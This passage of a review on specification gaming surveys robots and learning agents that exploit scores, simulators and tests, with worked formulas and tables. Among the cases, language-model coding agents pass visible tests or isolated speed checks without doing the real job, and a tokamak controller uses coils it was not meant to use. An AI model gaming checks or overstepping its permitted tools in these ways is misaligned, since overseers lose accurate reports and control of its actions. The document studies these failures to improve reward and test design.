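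Some designers add such terms before anything goes wrong. *GeCCo* (2025) rewarded a legged robot for touching the right places with its feet. Because this could encourage hasty movements, the training also penalised foot speeds above 1.75 metres per second during walking. Humanoids need even more of this work because their bodies allow many lopsided or unstable gaits. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes extensive reward design and imitation of recorded movements as the usual remedies.

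**A four-legged robot that jittered its feet.** The clearest recent simulator exploit comes from Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*. Their robot weighs 1.2 kg and has two motors in each of its four legs. They trained some of its policies in the MuJoCo simulator with SAC. The reward at each step was simply the distance the robot had moved in the desired direction:

reward = (new position − old position) · desired direction

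In early experiments by Lupu and colleagues, policies earned high rewards by switching the motors rapidly between extremes, which made the feet jitter and pushed the simulated robot forward. The real robot could not reproduce this movement. The researchers show the behaviour in a video but give no scores for these policies.

The exploit closely resembles that of the evolved soft robots that vibrated across the floor. Reinforcement learning produced this one, which is good evidence that this kind of exploit can arise without a population of competing controllers.

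To repair the simulator, Lupu and colleagues sent rapid commands to the simulated motors and adjusted the softness and damping of the simulated contact until the robot stopped sliding. They also made the simulated motors respond more slowly, with a time constant of 0.12 seconds. If this lag acts as a first-order low-pass filter, it weakens jitter much more than walking, because a command that reverses every 0.12 seconds keeps only about 30 per cent of its amplitude, while a leg movement that repeats once a second keeps about 80 per cent.

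After the repairs, they trained 2,304 policies in simulation and tested ten on the real robot. Those ten had simulated speeds from 13 to 23 cm per second, and all of them walked in the right direction to some extent. But the fastest policy in simulation came sixth on the real robot, so the simulated score was still a poor guide to which policy was best.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) gives more detail on the rewards and scores for a simulated humanoid that crept, twisted and kept its feet down. Bora trained the legs and waist of the 1.91 m robot with PPO. The measurements come from one continuous series of training runs in simulation, so they can't show how common such behaviour is or how it would turn out on hardware.

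The first problem appeared when the robot had to stand still. Its reward for following a speed command was

exp(−(commanded speed − actual speed)² / 0.5²)

With a commanded speed of zero, this reward is 1 for a robot that stands still and 0.85 for one that drifts at 0.2 metres per second. The robot crept forward every time. The reward curve is flat at its top, so a very slow drift barely lowers the reward, and even a small benefit from moving can outweigh the loss. If stepping forward makes balancing easier and so adds 0.4 times the speed to the reward, the best speed is about 0.05 metres per second instead of zero.

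Bora added a penalty of 1.5 times the speed whenever the command was zero, which reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. Unlike the original reward, this penalty has a definite slope even at the slowest speeds. The square root in the Khepera's score had a similar effect.

The second problem began when Bora removed a penalty for turning the waist that came from a reward for a robot with different hips. On rough ground, the humanoid then kept its waist twisted to the 45-degree limit at every step. The problem did not show in the recorded statistics, where the twisted robot had a higher average reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (in 2.8 per cent of cases against 5.3). In the final version, the robot receives a target angle for its waist and earns a reward for matching it.

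The robot walked better by these measures with its waist twisted, so correcting the twist made its walking worse. The twist was a fault only because Bora wanted the robot to be able to use its waist, which was no longer part of the reward.

The third problem was in a test of progress, not in the reward. The humanoid had to copy a movement in which it stood on one leg and lifted the other. Training moved on to a larger lift whenever the average error was below 0.25 radians. The robot kept both feet on the ground, and its lifting hip missed the target by 1.03 radians, or 59 degrees. It still passed all seven checks because the average covered ten joints over the entire movement. If the hip was wrong for 30 per cent of the time, it added only 1.03 × 0.3 / 10, or about 0.03 radians, to the average.

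A separate measure of foot height also looked encouraging during training, at 61 to 69 per cent of the target, but only because of the random noise that PPO adds to the actions. The noise was strong at the ankles and tipped the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass. Without the noise, the robot didn't lift its foot at all. This kind of misleading measurement couldn't occur with an evolved controller tested without action noise.

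Changing the reward didn't help, because the movement Bora had designed was impossible. In the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot, so it would have fallen over. Falling carried a large penalty, so it made sense for the controller to keep both feet down. Bora tried seven changes to the reward and training before checking the pose.

Bora fixed this by leaning the supporting leg by 20 degrees and sending the corrected movement straight to the motors, leaving the policy to make adjustments. The foot then stayed clear of the ground throughout the movement, even without adjustments. Bora also replaced the average error with the largest error among the joints that had to move, and required the lifted foot to carry almost no weight.

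Repairing the simulator can also fail. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a simulator until its simulated sensor readings match those from the real robot. The humanoid Digit fell backwards under the original policy, so the real robot never produced a successful example of backward walking. The method could not find settings that reproduced the fall in simulation, and policies trained further in the adjusted simulator failed in the same way. Nothing shows that the original policy had exploited a particular error, but the method needs useful data from the real robot, and a policy that fails immediately provides very little.

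## What the cases share and why designers did not foresee them

The table compares sixteen of the cases described so far. Reinforcement learning produced the last one, and evolutionary search produced the rest.

| Case | What the score measured | What people expected | Result | Did it do the job? | How the researchers found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khepera, first driving score | Wheel speed and distance from walls | Travelling without collisions | Fast circles in the widest open space | No | Watching it |
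| Khepera with a charger | The same, over a life limited by the battery | Regular recharging | Returns just before the battery ran out | Yes | Tracking its position and recording the network |
| Light-seeking robots | Arrivals at the lamp | Steering towards the light | Looping or reversing to the lamp | Yes | Watching them |
| Khepera and cylinder | Time near the cylinder | Classifying the object, then acting | Rocking beside the cylinder | Yes | Analysing its responses |
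| Camera robot | Closeness to a triangle | Recognising the shape | Turning until two image patches differed | With these two shapes | Tracing signals through the network |
| Beer's agent | Final distance from the object | Responding to shape | Responding mainly to width | With the usual objects | Testing new objects |
| Maze with two turns | Closeness to the right destination | Remembering two signals | Storing the turns in its position | Most of the time | Moving the robot mid-trial |
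| Food and poison | Correct choices | Learning each food | Reversing the last result | No | Noticing nearly empty networks |
| Trail-following program | Trail cells reached, less steps off the trail | One step too many at the end | Counting steps | On some trails | Lengthening the trail and reading the program |
| Sims's walkers | Average speed over the ground | Limbs or snake-like movement | Tall bodies that fell over | No | Watching them |
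| Krcah's jumpers | Height of the block that started lowest | Jumping | Falling head first | No | Very high scores, then watching |
| Soft robots | Distance moved | A gait | Vibrating on a simulator error | No | Not reported |
| Six-legged robot | Speed, for each pattern of foot contact | No gait without foot contact | Walking on its elbows | Yes | Watching a gait they had thought impossible |
| Arm with a disabled gripper | Number of places the box reached | Clumsy pushing | Forcing the gripper open | Yes | Not reported |
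| Arm with a dead motor | Reaching the target | Turning directly towards it | Whipping the elbow | Yes | A slow search, then watching |
| Four-legged robot in MuJoCo | Distance in the desired direction | Walking | Jittering its feet | No | The real robot could not do it |

The robot did the job in six of the sixteen cases, failed in six, and succeeded only under some conditions in the other four. Researchers chose which cases to write about, so these numbers don't show how often evolved controllers succeed.

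For the cylinder, the camera robot, Beer's agent and the maze, the table lists what an outside observer would probably expect, not an expectation the researchers stated. Carvalho and Nolfi already knew that a robot can store a turn in its position, and the Sussex group wanted circuits that no engineer would design, so the researchers were surprised mostly by the details.

Most of the failures were easy to see once somebody watched the robot. For example, a falling tower looks nothing like a walking robot. But a robot that uses its position to keep track of a turn looks much like one that remembers the turn internally, and Beer's agent seems to recognise circles until it is tested with a wide circle. In those cases, the researchers had to change the test or analyse the controller to find out how it worked.

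### Controllers that the score cannot tell apart

Two controllers that produce the same path get the same score, whatever happens inside them. So a robot could succeed in the maze by using its position instead of memory, and in the food experiment by alternating instead of learning.

A score can also leave a great deal open on purpose. Tuci, Massera and Nolfi (2009), in *Active categorical perception in an evolved anthropomorphic robotic arm*, evolved a simulated arm that had to tell a sphere from an ellipsoid by touch. The sphere had a radius of 2.5 cm, and the ellipsoid's longest radius was 3 cm. Two output neurons gave the arm's answer as a point in a square with sides of length 1. The score had one part for keeping the palm on the object and another for keeping the answers apart:

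F2 = 1 − (overlap between the two sets of answers) / (area of the smaller set)

Each set is the smallest rectangle that contains all the arm's answers for one shape. The arm could earn F2 only if it had a perfect score for touching the object. Tuci and colleagues added that condition because they thought the arm needed contact to tell the shapes apart, but they left the rest of its movement free.

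The best three of eight runs ended with perfect or nearly perfect scores. Yet one of the best controllers gave all its answers, for both shapes, within a rectangle of about 0.002 by 0.003. The formula scores answers that barely avoid overlapping as highly as answers far apart. A designer picturing the arm's answers might instead have put "sphere" in one corner of the square and "ellipsoid" in the opposite one.

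Having a person judge the robot doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' collection, retells a case in which people compared video clips of a robot hand that was learning to grasp objects. The hand moved between the camera and the object, so on screen it appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers had to add visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

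Identical scores don't explain the falling towers, however, because Sims's score favoured a falling tower over a walking creature. Even in the maze, equal scores show only that an unexpected controller could evolve, not why it evolved instead of the expected one.

### Solutions that are easy to find

One possible reason evolution finds unexpected solutions is that they are more common than the intended ones. For example, more of the light-seeking robots' possible controllers produce spinning than the intended behavior. Falling towers may not be common among all possible bodies, but they are easier to reach than a working gait. Standing still is also easier to reach for a robot that earns a bonus for staying upright.

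Comparing evolved controllers with random ones can show how much a result depends on selection. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) evolved pairs of networks for simulated robots, one for acting and one for predicting. Fitness depended only on how well the predictions succeeded, not on performing any task. Fifty times for each arena size, the researchers also generated 5,000 random pairs and kept the best, using as many evaluations as one evolutionary run. The evolved pairs reached significantly higher fitness in every arena size, so their success didn't come just from trying many controllers. Similarly, running all 65,536 light-seeking controllers in a simulated pen would show how many reach the lamp as well as how many spin.

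Some surprising behaviors are rare. The step counter that reached the full reward without overshooting evolved in only one of 50 populations, and the elbow-walker might not have survived an ordinary search for speed.

A common solution should also be easier to foresee than a rare one. A designer who watched a few hundred random light-seeking controllers would see many of them spin. The large share of spinning controllers in the search space therefore helps explain why spinning evolved, but not why nobody predicted it.

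### Plans in an observer's terms

Designers tend to divide a task into actions that an observer could name. Nolfi first divided clearing the arena this way, listing actions from exploring to releasing the object. He then showed that exploring could be divided further, into driving forward when no sensor is active and turning left at a certain speed when the right-hand sensors are active. The first list is a distal description, and the finer one is close to a proximal description.

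The search never uses the first list. It changes connection weights and keeps the changes that raise the score, so the controller does not need a separate part for each item on the list. This explains the cylinder robot well, because "recognise the object" was a step in an observer's description that the network did not need. It also fits the mismatch between Nolfi's evolved modules and the behaviours he could name.

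Lehman and colleagues describe another example, from experiments by Sara Mitri and colleagues with small wheeled robots that could switch on a blue light. The robots had to find food and avoid poison. When robots competed, the experimenters expected them to stop lighting up at the food, because the light could attract rivals. Some robots lit up anyway, but behind the food, where the others couldn't see them. The experimenters had thought of keeping a secret as a matter of the light alone, but the robot's position also determined what others could see. (The evidence for the hiding is a personal communication to Lehman and colleagues.)

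The problem with the vibrating soft robots was a fault in the simulated physics, not that the designers thought in an observer's terms. The designers wanted robots that moved a long way, and the score measured just that. People can also plan in proximal terms, as Braitenberg did with his crossed wires.

### Behaviour that one has to run to know

Even a designer who knows every connection may not be able to tell what a robot will do. Lehman and colleagues cite a 1936 result by Alan Turing as showing that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. But Turing's result applies to programs that may run forever, and a ten-second simulation always ends. It also doesn't rule out shortcuts in particular cases. For example, school physics is enough to predict that a tall tower will fall over and how far its centre of mass will move.

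For most of these robots, the number of possible controllers is a greater obstacle. The Khepera in the corridor had 20 adjustable parameters. With only ten values for each, there would be 10²⁰ controllers, and testing each for 24 seconds on one robot would take about 76 trillion years. Tuci and colleagues' arm had 420 parameters. To foresee what will evolve, a designer has to predict how controllers nobody has seen will behave and which of them the search will reach.

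An agent's surroundings make exploits harder to foresee. Dharna and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning agent that played a boat-racing game for points. It circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, scoring about 20 per cent more than human players on average. The scoring rule looked reasonable by itself, but the loophole depended on where the targets were and how quickly they came back.

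On real hardware, evolution may exploit surroundings that do not appear in any plan. Dharna and colleagues also retell an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who tried to evolve a circuit that produced a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors normally used for timing. The evolved circuit used the tracks on its board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers, so a complete diagram of the circuit would not have shown where the signal came from. The score was based on only two milliseconds of output, and the signal was stable enough over that time.

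This explanation fits Beer's agent and the cylinder robot, whose behaviour depends on many small movements. But analysis can sometimes replace running the controller, as Beer showed with his successful prediction about very wide diamonds.

### Requirements too obvious to state

Designers may also leave out a requirement because it never occurs to them that a design might violate it. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that performed twice as well as earlier designs and met every formal requirement, but had one lens more than 20 metres thick. In another case, physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon got one with all the atoms at the same point. After they corrected their model, the next result violated a different physical law.

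A controller for a physical machine can make the same kind of mistake. Dharna and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning controller for a tokamak, a fusion machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, but it used coils intended for another purpose, which put the machine under heavy mechanical strain. An engineer would have known not to use them. The operators asked the researchers not to repeat the experiment, and the researchers retrained the controller without access to those coils.

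Sometimes a routine precaution excludes an odd solution without anyone noticing. Simulated humanoids usually train under a rule that ends the trial when the torso drops too low. The rule saves computing time and makes it easier to learn from the steps before a fall. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed it to see what would appear. Like Cully's team, they sorted gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and they thought a gait with no foot contact was impossible. The humanoid fell over immediately and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground.

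Missing requirements explain the falling towers and Bora's humanoid with the twisted waist, but not the cylinder robot or the arm with the dead motor, which did what the designers wanted. In the maze and food experiments, the missing requirement was about the mechanism, that the robot should remember or the network should learn. The experimenters had not forgotten this requirement, but they couldn't enforce it with a score based on behaviour.

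### How often designers do foresee the result

The claim that designers rarely foresee such solutions depends heavily on collected stories. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author, which gave people a reason to send in good stories but not to report experiments that went as planned.

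The collection therefore has no count of the experiments without surprises. Its 90 stories would be one for every eleven experiments if the researchers who saw the request had run 1,000 between them, but fewer than one in a thousand if they had run 100,000. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common, but their method can show only that it happens in many kinds of experiment.

There could also be more cases than the stories suggest. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually report the final, successful experiment and leave out the bugs and bad scores that came before it. Researchers forget such episodes or retire without writing them down.

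Dharna and colleagues collected 26 more anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented, and verified the details with some of the researchers involved. These anecdotes were also selected, and two members of the team, Lehman and Clune, led the earlier collection. Dharna and colleagues argue that the elbow-walker and the hip-walker show that evolution and reinforcement learning routinely find similar exploits. But the two searches used almost the same measure of foot contact, and both looked for robots at every value of it. The similarity may come from the measure as much as from anything general about the two methods. The hip-walker is better evidence that designers fail to foresee exploits, because Batra and colleagues considered zero foot contact impossible even though the elbow-walker had already been published.

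Surprise is also hard to verify afterwards. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was, and ask them to trust the experimenters, who know best whether they were surprised. That is reasonable for a fresh result, but many of the stories were decades old, and people can remember a surprise as larger or smaller than it was. For example, the retelling of the step counter story includes a perfect score that the original paper doesn't report. Predictions written down before the run would be stronger evidence.

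Some designers did foresee possible exploits. Floreano and Mondada recognised that their robot with a charger might only drive in circles, and Sims guarded his contests against falling towers. Both had seen a similar exploit before or learned of one in the same line of work. Lehman and colleagues say that experienced researchers develop better intuitions but are still surprised in new simulations.

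Other researchers made the score less specific in order to be surprised. *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics* (2010) replaced a task score with scores for curiosity and discovery, in the hope that a simulated robot with eight infrared sensors would develop "interesting" behaviours. Batra and colleagues rewarded gaits for being new. Kenneth Stanley thought of novelty search, which selects for difference instead of progress towards a goal, after an alien face unexpectedly turned into a car while he was breeding pictures by hand. The designers of experiments like these want unforeseen results, so such results shouldn't be counted as failures of foresight.

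### Attempts to measure it

Some papers report how often a particular solution evolved, as with the rocking Khepera and the step counter, but these figures show only how reliably one set-up leads to one result. Estimating how often designers fail to foresee what evolves would require a sample of experiments chosen without regard to their outcome, with the designers' expectations recorded beforehand. Lehman and colleagues suggested a survey of researchers as a first step, but it would still rely on what people remember and are willing to call surprising.

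Studies of reward design come closer. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), researchers asked teams that had published work on self-driving cars how they had chosen their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. This suggests that first attempts often fall short, though a designer may adjust a reward because learning is slow rather than because the car has found a loophole. The researchers knew of no study of what this trial and error leads to.

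In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for simplified driving tasks over four rounds. The researchers then checked the resulting behaviour for seven faults, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. The fault count doesn't depend on whether anyone felt surprised. However, a list made in advance can include only faults somebody has thought of, so it would miss the most unexpected ones.

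*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested whether practitioners could choose the reward that better matched another person's preferences. That is easier than predicting everything a robot might do with that reward.

Researchers could routinely record such faults when they test robots. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends describing both common and surprising failures and reporting how often each happened. In its example, six policies were trained on the same data to handle a bowl. One policy missed the bowl nine times, while three others never missed it. Viewers could not have seen this difference in a single impressive video of any one policy.

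The most systematic figures from 2026 come from software rather than robots. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents (language models that write programs) a set of visible tests, then checks their work with a hidden set. The gap between the two results measures how far an agent has satisfied the visible tests without doing the whole job. This gap depended more on the capability of the underlying model than on how the agent searched for solutions.

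*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured the same kind of failure in successive versions of an agent, selected by their scores on other tasks. The agents tried to speed up small pieces of code, and the researchers tested whether the gain survived when the code ran inside a larger program. The first version exploited the isolated speed test in 55 per cent of 38 cases. Two later versions did so in 39 and 32 per cent, and a version designed by people in 39 per cent. Selecting agents by score can therefore coincide with less exploitation, although the difference between 39 and 32 per cent is only three cases.

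Neither result gives a rate for robots, whose movements and surroundings allow other kinds of exploit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which bears more directly on foresight, studied people who used AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which language models rewrite programs. Before each search, an automated critic checked the set-up against exploits that the developers already knew. The critic caught many common exploits, but new ones still often appeared during the search. One program created a new type of list in which "length" had a different meaning.

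### Goodhart's law and the solutions that worked

Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, usually reads "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Both collections of anecdotes use it to explain why high scores can go with bad behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more exact version by Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward is "hackable" if optimising it can lower the true reward. Let S be the score and T a measure of what the designer really wants. The score is hackable if there are two controllers, a and b, for which

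S(b) > S(a) but T(b) < T(a)

Krcah's creatures fit this exactly, because those that fell head first outscored those that actually jumped. Simulator exploits also fit if S is the distance in the simulator and T is the distance on a real robot.

Goodhart's law can't explain the surprises from the light-seeking robots or the arm that forced its gripper open, because in both cases the score remained a good measure of what the designers wanted. The designers of the light-seeking robots wanted them to reach the lamp, and the score counted how often they did, so a looping robot that arrived more often was also better at the intended task. The arm moved the box to more places by forcing its gripper open, which improved both its score and its performance at the intended task.

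In some cases the answer depends on T, the aim, and the law can't be applied until someone has stated it. If Carvalho and Nolfi wanted the robot to reach its destination, storing the turns in its position was a valid solution. If they wanted it to remember the signals, the score no longer measured what they wanted. For Beer's agent, the answer likewise depends on whether the aim concerned width or shape.

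The law also does not help much in predicting which scores will cause trouble. According to *SpecBench*, Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every stand-in for the true aim can be hacked, which would include many scores that worked well in practice. Whether a search finds the flaw depends on the robot, its surroundings and how the search proceeds.

Good and bad surprises both arise because a search tests far more controllers than a person can imagine and compares them only by score. Suppose one random controller in a million scores highly by doing something nobody has thought of. A designer who considers ten possibilities will almost certainly miss it, but a search that tests a million random controllers has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one like it. Real searches build on partial successes, so the actual chance may be much higher or lower. The calculation is the same whether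 the controller exploits a bug or finds a better way to reach the lamp.

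## Changing the score, the tests or the simulator

Designers can't examine millions of controllers in advance, but they decide how to score them, which trials to run and what physics to simulate. Researchers have tried changing each of these to bring evolved behaviour closer to what they want.

### How much of the solution to put into the score

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveys experiments with real robots and sorts their fitness functions into seven classes by how much the designer had to know about the solution beforehand. The table applies each class to a robot that has to reach a lamp.

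| Class | Prior knowledge | What the robot earns points for |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Copying the wheel speeds a person used to drive it to the lamp |
| Behavioural | High | Turning towards the brighter side |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | Moving at all, then, in later generations, reaching the lamp |
| Tailored | Moderate | Reaching the lamp, plus time spent facing it |
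| Environmental incremental | Moderate | Reaching the lamp, in an arena that gets harder over the generations |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Reaching the lamp while rivals can push it away |
| Aggregate | Very low | Reaching the lamp by any means |

A detailed score can rule out good solutions. If Watson and colleagues had rewarded their robots for turning towards the brighter side, the looping robots would have lost points on every lap, because they always turn the same way. Even a reward for being close to the lamp assumes that a shorter straight-line distance means progress. Nelson and colleagues point out that this distance may be a poor guide in a building with many walls and corridors, where the way to the lamp can lead away from it at first.

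An aggregate score avoids these assumptions but may leave the search with nothing to select on. In one of Nelson and colleagues' examples, a robot has to collect objects and carry them to a nest, and its score is the number of objects there at the end. Suppose one random controller in a million delivers an object, and each generation has 100 controllers. The first delivery will then take about 10,000 generations on average. Until then every controller scores zero, so selection can't favour any of them. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem, and it led most of them to dismiss aggregate scores for years.

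Nelson and colleagues suggest using a tailored score until the robots can barely do the task, then scoring only success or failure and letting the robots compete. They argue that detailed scores mostly optimise strategies people have already designed. The most complex behaviours they found combined only three or four simpler ones. They cite four papers for these behaviours, three of which used scores that built in little prior knowledge. That is a small sample, and as they note, researchers probably didn't publish most failed attempts.

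The classes also leave out knowledge that the designer builds into the sensors and the arena. Floreano and Mondada used a short fitness formula for their homing Khepera, but they also put a charger in the arena with a lamp above it.

Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, place a score on three scales instead of one.

| Scale | One end | Other end |
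|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Functional: the causes of the behaviour, such as the rhythm of a leg controller | Behavioural: its effects, such as the distance covered |
| Where the measurement comes from | External: outside equipment, such as an overhead camera | Internal: the robot's own sensors |
| How many requirements it contains | Explicit: many terms | Implicit: few terms |

(Nelson and colleagues use "behavioural" almost the other way round, for scores that measure how a robot acts and not what it achieves.)

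A functional score gives the closest match to the designer's plan but can miss a fault in the body. If a wheel wears down and the robot starts to veer, a score based only on the controller's output won't change. A behavioural score makes the controller compensate for the wheel, but it may also produce a robot that crawls when the designer wanted it to walk.

Floreano and Urzelai compare two imaginary scores for a legged robot:

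f₁ = 2a + b·d

f₂ = c + d

The term a rewards a planned leg rhythm, b is the distance covered, c is the current sent to the motors, and d is high while the robot's belly is off the floor. They prefer scores like f₂ for autonomous robots because f₂ needs no outside equipment and no knowledge of the right rhythm, but they admit that it might produce a robot that dances without getting anywhere. If c and d each run from 0 to 1, a dancer and a good walker can both score 2. A score using only b would separate them, so the problem with f₂ is its choice of terms rather than their small number.

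Internal measurements miss whatever the robot can't sense. An overhead camera would have recorded the corner collisions that the Khepera didn't detect on its two-sensor side.

Designers can't use either scheme to predict which scores will reward the wrong behavior, and Floreano and Urzelai say that theirs is not a recipe. Krcah's two jumping scores belong in the same place in each scheme, because both used one height measured from outside the creature. But the first could reward a tall creature for standing still, and the second rewarded falling head first.

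### Rewarding new behaviour instead of progress

Scoring robots by their distance to a goal can also lead the search into a dead end. If a corridor ends at a wall with the goal just behind it, a robot that drives down the corridor scores better than one that has started on the longer route to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, removed the goal from the score. Their novelty search selects controllers that behave differently from earlier ones.

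1. The experimenter chooses a way to describe behaviour. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used its final position.
2. The computer tests each controller and compares its behaviour with that of the current population and with an archive of earlier behaviours.
3. It calculates the controller's novelty, which is the average distance to the k most similar behaviours:

   ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ_i)

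Here x is the new behaviour and μ_1 to μ_k are its nearest neighbours. If k is 3 and the neighbours are 2, 4 and 6 units away, the novelty is 4.
4. Controllers with high novelty reproduce, and those above a threshold also enter the archive.
5. A separate check ends the search when a robot reaches the goal.

Lehman and Stanley compared this with ordinary selection for closeness to the goal and with random selection. The simulated robot had six distance sensors and four sensors that showed the direction of the goal. All three searches used the same algorithm, which starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Each run stopped after 250,000 tests if no robot had succeeded.

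| Selection by | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not reported |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,300 tests on average, against 56,300 for selection by closeness. In the hard maze, the way to the goal first leads through places with much lower scores, and selecting for closeness worked no better than choosing at random. (A later passage in the paper gives it four successes instead of three.)

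What a description of a robot's behavior records matters more than how precise it is. When Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into only 16 squares and treated all robots ending in the same square as identical, novelty search still solved it, though it needed about three times as many tests. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so the search discarded some that were on the right route.

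Novelty search failed in the open maze because the robots could keep finding new places outside it without learning to get through the corridors. It works best when the environment offers few easy ways to do something new.

Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, and report that those evolved with novelty search walked significantly further than those selected for distance. A score for distance can favour the robot that falls furthest. Novelty search also rewards a few ways of falling, but after that a robot has to stay upright for longer to do something new. Novelty search might not have stopped Sims's creatures from evolving into towers that fell over, because they could change their bodies, and each taller tower would have landed with its centre of mass in a new place.

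Novelty search removes one cause of failure, a score that leads the search away from the goal. It does not fix errors in the simulator, and could even favor robots that exploit them, because a robot that slips through a wall reaches places no other robot has been. The designer also still has to write the check for success, which can have the same loopholes as a fitness function.

A related score needs no measurement of position. In *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics*, the computer sorts the robot's sensor readings and motor commands into groups of similar situations and scores curiosity as

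F = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of time the robot spends in situation i. The score rises as the robot divides its time more evenly among more situations. Its designers warn that it can reward a robot for dancing in front of a wall. A dancer that divides its time equally among four situations scores log 4, or 1.39. An explorer that spends 90 per cent of its time in open space and 1 per cent in each of ten other situations scores only 0.56.

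In the medium maze, the 100 best robots evolved for novelty visited 21 per cent of the squares at least ten times, against 13 per cent for those evolved for curiosity. Among all the robots tested during the runs, the figure was slightly higher for curiosity, at 55 per cent against 49. Scoring robots on novelty or curiosity encourages exploration without selecting for a particular job.

### Trials that selection did not use

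In *Automatic synthesis of controllers for real robots based on preprogrammed behaviors*, Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen evolved controllers for a maze with two turns, much like Carvalho and Nolfi's. Two flashing lights showed a small wheeled robot called an e-puck which way to go. Each controller had 40 simulated trials, and the starting point varied by up to 5 cm to either side and 10 cm forward or back. After evolution, the researchers tested the controllers in 100 new trials for each of the four combinations of lights.

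The new trials matter because the best score in a population is partly luck. Suppose 100 controllers each have a true success rate of 80 per cent, and each is tested in 40 trials. The luckiest will usually succeed in 37 or more, a measured rate above 92 per cent. A fresh set of trials brings the estimate back towards 80 per cent.

New trials from the same range of conditions reveal little about how a controller will behave outside it. In *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Pinville, Koos and colleagues distinguish robustness, the ability to cope with conditions close to those used in evolution, from broader generalisation. Experimenters usually score controllers in only one or a few environments, which guarantees neither. Beer's test with wide circles went outside the range and showed that the agent responded to width, which random starting positions would never have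 revealed.

Floreano and Urzelai tested evolved controllers on a type of robot they had not evolved on. The original robot, a Khepera, had to drive over a black patch to switch on a lamp, then go to a grey area beneath the lamp and stay there. Its score was the share of 500 time steps spent on the grey area with the lamp on. In one version, evolution set the strengths of the network's connections. In another, it set only the rules for changing those strengths, which started at random in every trial. On the new robot, controllers with evolved rules could still do the task, while those with fixed connections did badly because they had become tuned to the Khepera's sensors and wheels.

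A held-out condition stops being a fair test once it influences selection. If an experimenter evolves twenty controllers and publishes the one that does best in a new arena, they have selected for that arena and need a different one to test how well the controller generalises.

Experimenters also have to choose what to change, and an unforeseen solution may depend on something nobody thought of. Watching the robot can help because the viewer can notice a fault without knowing what to look for. The supervisor who asked for a video of the flying soft robot had no particular bug in mind. But when two mechanisms produce the same movement, the experimenter has to disturb one of them to tell them apart, as Carvalho and Nolfi did by moving their robot mid-trial.

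The number of trials limits what any of these tests can show. Four of the ten controllers that Duarte and colleagues tested on the real robot each succeeded in all 16 of their trials. A controller that fails one time in six would still succeed in all 16 about 5 per cent of the time.

### Noise and minimal simulations

Adding noise to a simulation can keep a simulator exploit from raising a controller's score, while testing can expose the exploit only after it has evolved. Meyer and colleagues describe early work by Nick Jakobi and others, who evolved Khepera controllers for avoiding obstacles and seeking light. The real robot behaved most like the simulated one when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise.

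Jakobi then developed what he called minimal simulations, which model very little of the real world. *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error* (Jakobi, Husbands and Smith, 1998) describes the method in three steps.

1. The designer picks a "base set" of interactions between robot and surroundings that are enough for the desired behaviour, and simulates those. For a robot in a maze, this might include how its sensor readings change near a wall and how its wheels move it.
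2. Everything else in the simulation exists only because the program has to do something. The designer varies these features at random from trial to trial, so strongly that the only practical strategy is to ignore them.
3. The designer also varies the base set, but more gently. The variation has to cover the likely differences between simulation and reality without making the task impossible.

The second step distinguishes the method from just adding a little noise. Suppose a coding mistake makes a simulated wall always look slightly brighter on the left. A controller that exploits this scores 1.0 and one that ignores it scores 0.7, so selection favours the exploit. Now suppose that the brighter side is chosen at random in each trial, and that the exploit scores only 0.2 when the right side is brighter. Its average falls to 0.6, and selection favours the controller that ignores the brightness.

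The change only works if each controller has enough trials. The exploiting controller still wins half the time with one trial, 17 per cent of the time with ten, and about 4 per cent with forty. The variation also has to be large. If the left side were brighter in 70 per cent of trials, the exploit would average 0.76 and win again.

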